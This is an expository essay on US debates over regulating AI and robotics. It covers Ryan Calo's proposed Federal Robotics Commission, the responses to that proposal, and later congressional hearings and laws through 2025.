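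The House became more active in 2017 too. The AI Caucus' *Our Mission* records that Representative John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, launched the caucus that May to inform policymakers about AI, with Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, as co-chair. The two also introduced the FUTURE of AI Act, which would have created a federal advisory committee on AI's economic opportunities and its effects on American life. Such a committee would have done some of the monitoring Brockman had asked for, but this does not show that his testimony or the hearing led to the bill.

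In May 2025 the full committee held another hearing on leadership, called "Winning the AI Race". OpenAI and Microsoft had witnesses, as they had in 2016. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reported that Altman, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and the heads of two other companies urged a hands-off approach, which Lima-Strong called a notable shift for some of the industry's leaders. Brockman had not asked for regulation in 2016 either, but he had wanted the government to watch the field closely so that it could decide how to respond.

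## Calo's case for government expertise and legal change, and the case against it

Calo made his fullest argument for expertise in government two years before the AI hearing. He proposed a small federal body of technical experts on robotics and AI in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), a paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In November 2014 he made the same case in *Scientific American* (Gallagher Law Library, *A Federal Robotics Commission?*, 2014).

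Calo's opening example was Toyota cars that customers alleged had accelerated by themselves, causing death or injury. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, found that floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, but some experts suspected the software. NHTSA lacked the expertise to find out, so it asked NASA, whose engineers reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic cause. Calo did not think the government could rely on NASA for long, because NASA could not interrupt its work on Mars robots for every question about a driverless car or a delivery drone.

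### The Federal Robotics Commission

The commission would start with a handful of engineers and computer scientists, working beside experts in law and policy. The Brookings paper gives it six jobs:

- direct federal money to basic robotics research
- attract technologists who might not otherwise work for the government
- advise other agencies, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on drones and the Securities and Exchange Commission on high-speed trading
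- advise federal, state and local lawmakers
- bring together industry, government, academics and non-profit groups
- file briefs in court cases about complex interactions between software and hardware

The body Calo proposed would not write rules for using robots, "at least not in any initial incarnation", and he thought it would be a mistake to set up an enforcement agency so early.

Calo complained that agencies, states and courts were each learning about robots slowly and not sharing what they learned. In 2011 Nevada passed the first driverless car law. It defined an autonomous vehicle so broadly that it covered cars already on sale with automatic braking, and the state had to repeal the law and write a new definition. The FAA said that its expertise was in safety, not civil liberties, and formally considered the effect of drones on privacy only after heavy outside pressure. The Federal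 Communications Commission (FCC) had spent ten years studying "cognitive radio", which chooses its own frequency and power. Some critics thought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved robotic surgery too quickly by treating it like ordinary keyhole surgery.

Nevada is the best of these examples, because an engineer could have caught the mistake by reading the draft. A commission might also have helped the FCC judge warnings about interference that came from existing users of the airwaves, such as the Navy. But the FAA did not need a roboticist to know that drones with cameras can look into people's gardens. The Toyota case supports both sides, since NHTSA lacked the engineers it needed but got an answer by borrowing another agency's.

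*Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, cited bureaucratic precedents to question whether the commission would remain an adviser. Calo's own paper gives that doubt some support. He wrote that if robotics became as important as cars or broadcasting, the country would want the "kernel of an agency" that could eventually regulate it. One of his precedents was the Federal Radio Commission, which grew into the FCC.

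*When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue*, a 2014 article on the robotics news site Robohub, pointed out that Calo had not mentioned the National Robotics Initiative, the robotics caucus in Congress or the White House's work to coordinate the field. Calo had, however, considered the White House science office. He conceded that it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Congressional Research Service could each serve as a store of expertise, but he thought it would be awkward for a body that set standards or served Congress to start advising everyone else.

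The novelist Cory Doctorow could not think of a legal principle that would be useful for robots but not for computers. Calo replied that robots can hurt people. American law generally stops users from suing when a word processor crashes and destroys a document, but not when a fault causes physical harm. This difference explains why robots might need different liability rules, but it is a weaker reason for a separate agency. Calo himself said that a commission could be useful even if robots were just computers.

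### "Premature to write rules"

Calo repeated the idea after editing a roadmap for American robotics that experts presented to Congress. In Stanford CIS's *Robotics experts tell Congress the U.S. is in danger*, which reproduces part of a news story, he said "it's premature to write rules for artificial intelligence and for robotics", but that the government would increasingly need its own experts to ask the right questions before it approved new technologies. The story is undated, but it describes the roadmap as new. The roadmap came out on 7 November 2016, so Calo probably made the remark within weeks of his augmented reality testimony.

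According to the same story, he thought a commission could also review computer systems to make sure they stayed within the law. This went further than his 2014 proposal, because an agency that checks whether other people's systems are legal does more than give advice, even if it leaves the penalties to someone else.

The White House had taken a similar view of expertise and rules a month earlier. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council report that Brockman cited at the hearing, said that agencies needed "in-house technical expertise" to regulate AI well. It recommended that agencies recruit senior technical staff, give them enough "seats at the table" when setting policy, and make more use of schemes that lend staff between the federal government, universities and other employers. None of its 23 recommendations called for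 a robotics commission.

The council reported that people who answered its request for comments generally agreed that broad regulation of AI would be inadvisable at that time. Officials wanted agencies to first check whether existing rules already dealt with a risk, and to adapt those rules if they didn't. The FAA was already doing something like this. Its August 2016 rule allowed commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds, but only in daylight, at up to 400 feet and within the operator's sight. The agency planned to relax these limits as it learned how to do so safely.

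Calo had some part in the work behind the report. The University of Washington co-hosted the first of five public workshops, on AI, law and governance, in Seattle on 24 May 2016, and Calo later wrote that he had hosted it. The council also cited a Stanford study of AI's future that he had co-written. But the council did not credit any recommendation in its list to a particular workshop, so it is hard to tell how much influence he had.

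### Where Calo thought the law was unready

*Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Calo, 2017) sets out the legal questions in more detail. It is a guide for newcomers and mostly leaves those questions open. Calo wrote that it might not be "wise or even feasible" to pass general laws about AI so early, but that governments should build expertise, study AI's effects and perhaps make smaller changes to particular laws. In Stanford CIS's *Can Government Keep Up with Artificial Intelligence?*, he said more bluntly that there was "no possible way to have some omnibus AI law".

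One problem was intent, because much of criminal law depends on what a person meant to do, and much of tort law on what they could have foreseen. In the Brookings paper, Calo imagined a trading program that finds patterns in large amounts of harmless-looking data and arrives at what the law would otherwise treat as inside information. The traders do not understand how the program works, so prosecutors may have nobody to charge. In a simpler, real case, the artist Darius Kazemi made a program that bought random things on Amazon. If it bought something illegal where Kazemi lived, many statutes would not cover him, because he had not intended the purchase.

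Some members of Congress wanted to welcome driverless cars once they were safer than human drivers. Calo asked whether that meant drivers with or without the latest safety features, how much safer the cars had to be, and whether they had to be safer in all conditions or only overall. Someone would also have to decide whether the government, an independent tester or the manufacturer should check. More expertise would inform these decisions but not settle them, because measuring how often a car crashes does not determine how many crashes the public should accept.

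Calo also thought AI would put pressure on the constitutional limits on police searches, including the third-party doctrine that had worried the Tech Policy Lab. Courts had generally held that people cannot expect privacy in public places, which leaves them unprotected against software that can recognise every face in a street and work out private facts from someone's movements. Courts might also allow the government to use AI to search only for illegal activity, because the Supreme Court had held that nobody has a reasonable expectation of privacy in contraband. Calo asked whether people would want to live in a society that enforced its laws perfectly.

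Calo's essay refers to the AI hearing twice without saying that he testified or took part, although it lists his other work on AI policy, including the White House workshop and events for the National Science Foundation and the Department of Homeland Security. It also wrongly attributes the hearing to the Joint Economic Committee. *Artificial Intelligence Law and Policy* (Calo, 2017), the abstract for a talk that year, also mentions the Senate's hearing without claiming a role in it. In the essay, Calo also wrote that a search had found no hearings on AI in either chamber before 2016, which gives a little support to Cruz's claim to have held the first one, though Calo did not say how he had searched.

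### The case for holding back

On 17 November 2016, the day after Calo testified about augmented reality, Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, published advice for the next Congress and administration. In *2017 Policy Priorities*, Hagemann (2016) told them to "embrace forbearance and let the private sector lead". He wanted regulators to act on known costs and benefits, not hypothetical ones, and to intervene only when harm was a realistic prospect. He opposed any single mandatory safety standard and thought industry should regulate itself first, with help from independent testers and groups such as the Partnership on AI, which several large technology companies had formed.

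NHTSA had said that approving driverless cars before sale would require new legislation and a large increase in its resources. Hagemann replied that it was unclear whether the increase would lead to better results, and suggested that Congress take the lead instead. But members of Congress would need technical advice too, as Nevada's legislators had discovered.

He and Calo agreed on a good deal, and Calo thanked him in the 2017 essay. Both opposed general rules for AI, wanted public money for research into its effects on society, and thought it posed no threat to human existence in the foreseeable future. One of Calo's reasons for the last view was that nothing in AI research pointed towards intelligence as broad as a human's. That argument has dated in the same way as Moore's remark about "idiot savants".

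They disagreed about self-regulation. Calo wrote that the handful of companies dominating AI would prefer ethical standards to binding rules because they could change or ignore the standards without penalty. He still thought industry codes were worth having, but he thought the public should look at who wrote them and why.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made a broader case to a Senate Commerce Committee subcommittee on 12 December 2017. He rejected the "precautionary principle", under which people must prove a technology safe before using it. He preferred an "innovation principle", under which policymakers deal with risks as they arise or leave them to the market. "No new laws and regulations are needed simply because a company uses AI," he told the senators. A lender that discriminates breaks the law whether a person or a program makes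 the decision.

Castro also expected competition to correct some biased systems. If a lender's algorithm turned away minority applicants with good credit, other lenders could profit by serving them. This would work only if the other lenders could tell that those applicants were good risks. Lenders that had trained their systems on similar records, or bought the same software, might all reject the same people.

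### One expert body or experts in every agency?

Castro did say that policymakers should make sure financial regulators had the skills to oversee companies using AI for loans and investment advice. This was close to the White House's approach, in which each agency would have its own experts.

By 2017 Calo was also open to that approach. He listed the commission as one of several options, along with a federal advisory committee, a larger Congressional Research Service and technical staff in every branch of government. He still worried that officials without experts would have to take companies' word or would be unable to decide at all.

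Congress has mostly spread expertise across agencies. The AI in Government Act of 2020 created a centre at the General Services Administration to help agencies adopt AI, and required the government's personnel office to identify the skills needed for federal AI jobs. But the law mainly concerned agencies' own use of AI, and an agency that is good at using AI to process forms may still be unable to check a carmaker's software.

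The closest thing to Calo's commission is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST. The Commerce Department set it up as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and renamed it in June 2025. The centre tests AI models and works with companies through voluntary agreements. Like Calo's commission, it has technical staff and no power to make rules, but its remit is much narrower, since Calo wanted one body to advise on everything from surgical robots to stock trading.

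Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has since introduced a bill for a national robotics commission of 18 experts, according to the trade news site Manufacturing Dive. The commission would study American competitiveness and deliver its final report within two years, whereas Calo wanted a permanent staff that agencies could consult. Calo had warned in 2014 that countries investing more in robotics would overtake the United States. By 2023 China had about 1.8 million industrial robots in operation and was the world's largest market for them, according to Fortune (2025), though Japanese and European manufacturers still dominated global sales of large factory robots. These figures are not evidence that a commission would have made a difference.

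The best arrangement is probably a mixture of shared experts and agencies' own staff. AI experts are scarce and expensive, as Moore told the Senate, so it makes sense for agencies to share some of them. But the FDA's staff know far more about surgery than a general robotics office would, and they need enough technical knowledge to use the experts' advice.

### Does existing law adapt by itself?

Some of the best evidence for Castro's view comes from Calo. In the 2017 essay he rejected the common idea that law always falls behind technology. His example was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive practices that applies to any technology. The FTC has since used that power to investigate AI companies. In 2023 it began examining whether OpenAI had broken the ban through its handling of personal data or through false statements its models generated about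 people. The investigation shows that the agency can use an old law to question a new industry, but its ability to judge the answers depends partly on the expertise Calo was asking for.

Courts have adapted some law too. When Calo published his essay, the Supreme Court was considering whether police needed a warrant to demand a person's past location data from a mobile phone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it ruled that they generally do. The ruling addressed one of the gaps Calo had identified without new legislation from Congress.

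Other laws have not adapted as well. Calo's example was the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which rests partly on assumptions made about electronic messages before the modern internet existed. Cruz has also found existing law inadequate in at least one area. He co-wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in 2025 and makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such images when victims ask. The Act is a narrow law for a specific harm, the kind of legal change Calo had thought possible in 2017.

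### From "premature" to "long overdue"

Calo returned to the Senate Commerce Committee on 11 July 2024, when Cruz was its senior Republican. In *The Need to Protect Americans’ Privacy and the AI Accelerant*, Calo (2024) told the senators that privacy rules were "long overdue" and that AI was making the problem worse, because companies want more personal data to train their systems and can use AI to infer sensitive facts from ordinary information. He cited research that had used parents' activity on Twitter to identify postpartum depression with 83 percent accuracy. He also warned that companies could use what they knew about each customer to charge the most that person would pay.

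Calo asked Congress for a comprehensive privacy law with three main parts. Companies would have to limit the data they collected and kept. Inferring something sensitive about a person would carry the same obligations as collecting it directly. The law would restrict the misuse of data to protect people whose weaknesses companies could exploit.

Calo argued that such rules would help innovation by making people trust new products. He said the European Union refused to certify American privacy protection as adequate and did not let consumer data flow freely to the United States. That overstated the restriction, because a year earlier the European Commission had approved transfers to American companies that joined a privacy framework, though not to the country as a whole.

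Cruz agreed that Congress should set a national privacy standard, because companies faced a growing patchwork of state laws. But he opposed the main bill under discussion, the American Privacy Rights Act, saying it gave "far too much power" to the FTC, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript of the hearing. He warned against following "the European model" and credited America's technology boom partly to the government's hands-off approach to the early internet. In 2014, Calo had praised some of the same early decisions, but wrote that the government could not be as hands-off with machines that act on the physical world.

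Calo had changed his mind less than the two phrases suggest. In 2016 he thought it was too early for general rules about AI and robotics, and he told Rubio that privacy laws could help people trust augmented reality. In 2024 he asked for a privacy law that would apply to AI, not for a general AI law. But he now felt more urgency, and wanted Congress to pass binding rules without waiting for the government to acquire more experts.

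Waiting had become harder to defend by then. Getting expertise first is meant to prevent mistakes like Nevada's, but there is no date by which officials will know enough to act. In June 2025 the Congressional Research Service found that Congress had still not enacted any broad federal regulation of AI. Hagemann and Castro could see that as a success, since they wanted the government to hold back. For Calo it meant companies had spent years collecting data under rules he considered inadequate.

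In his testimony, Calo still asked for expertise, but through older institutions rather than a Federal Robotics Commission, which he did not mention. He urged Congress to fund NIST properly and to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on new technologies for about twenty years before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. He wrote that hearings were important but that there was "no substitute for a dedicated, interdisciplinary, bipartisan staff".
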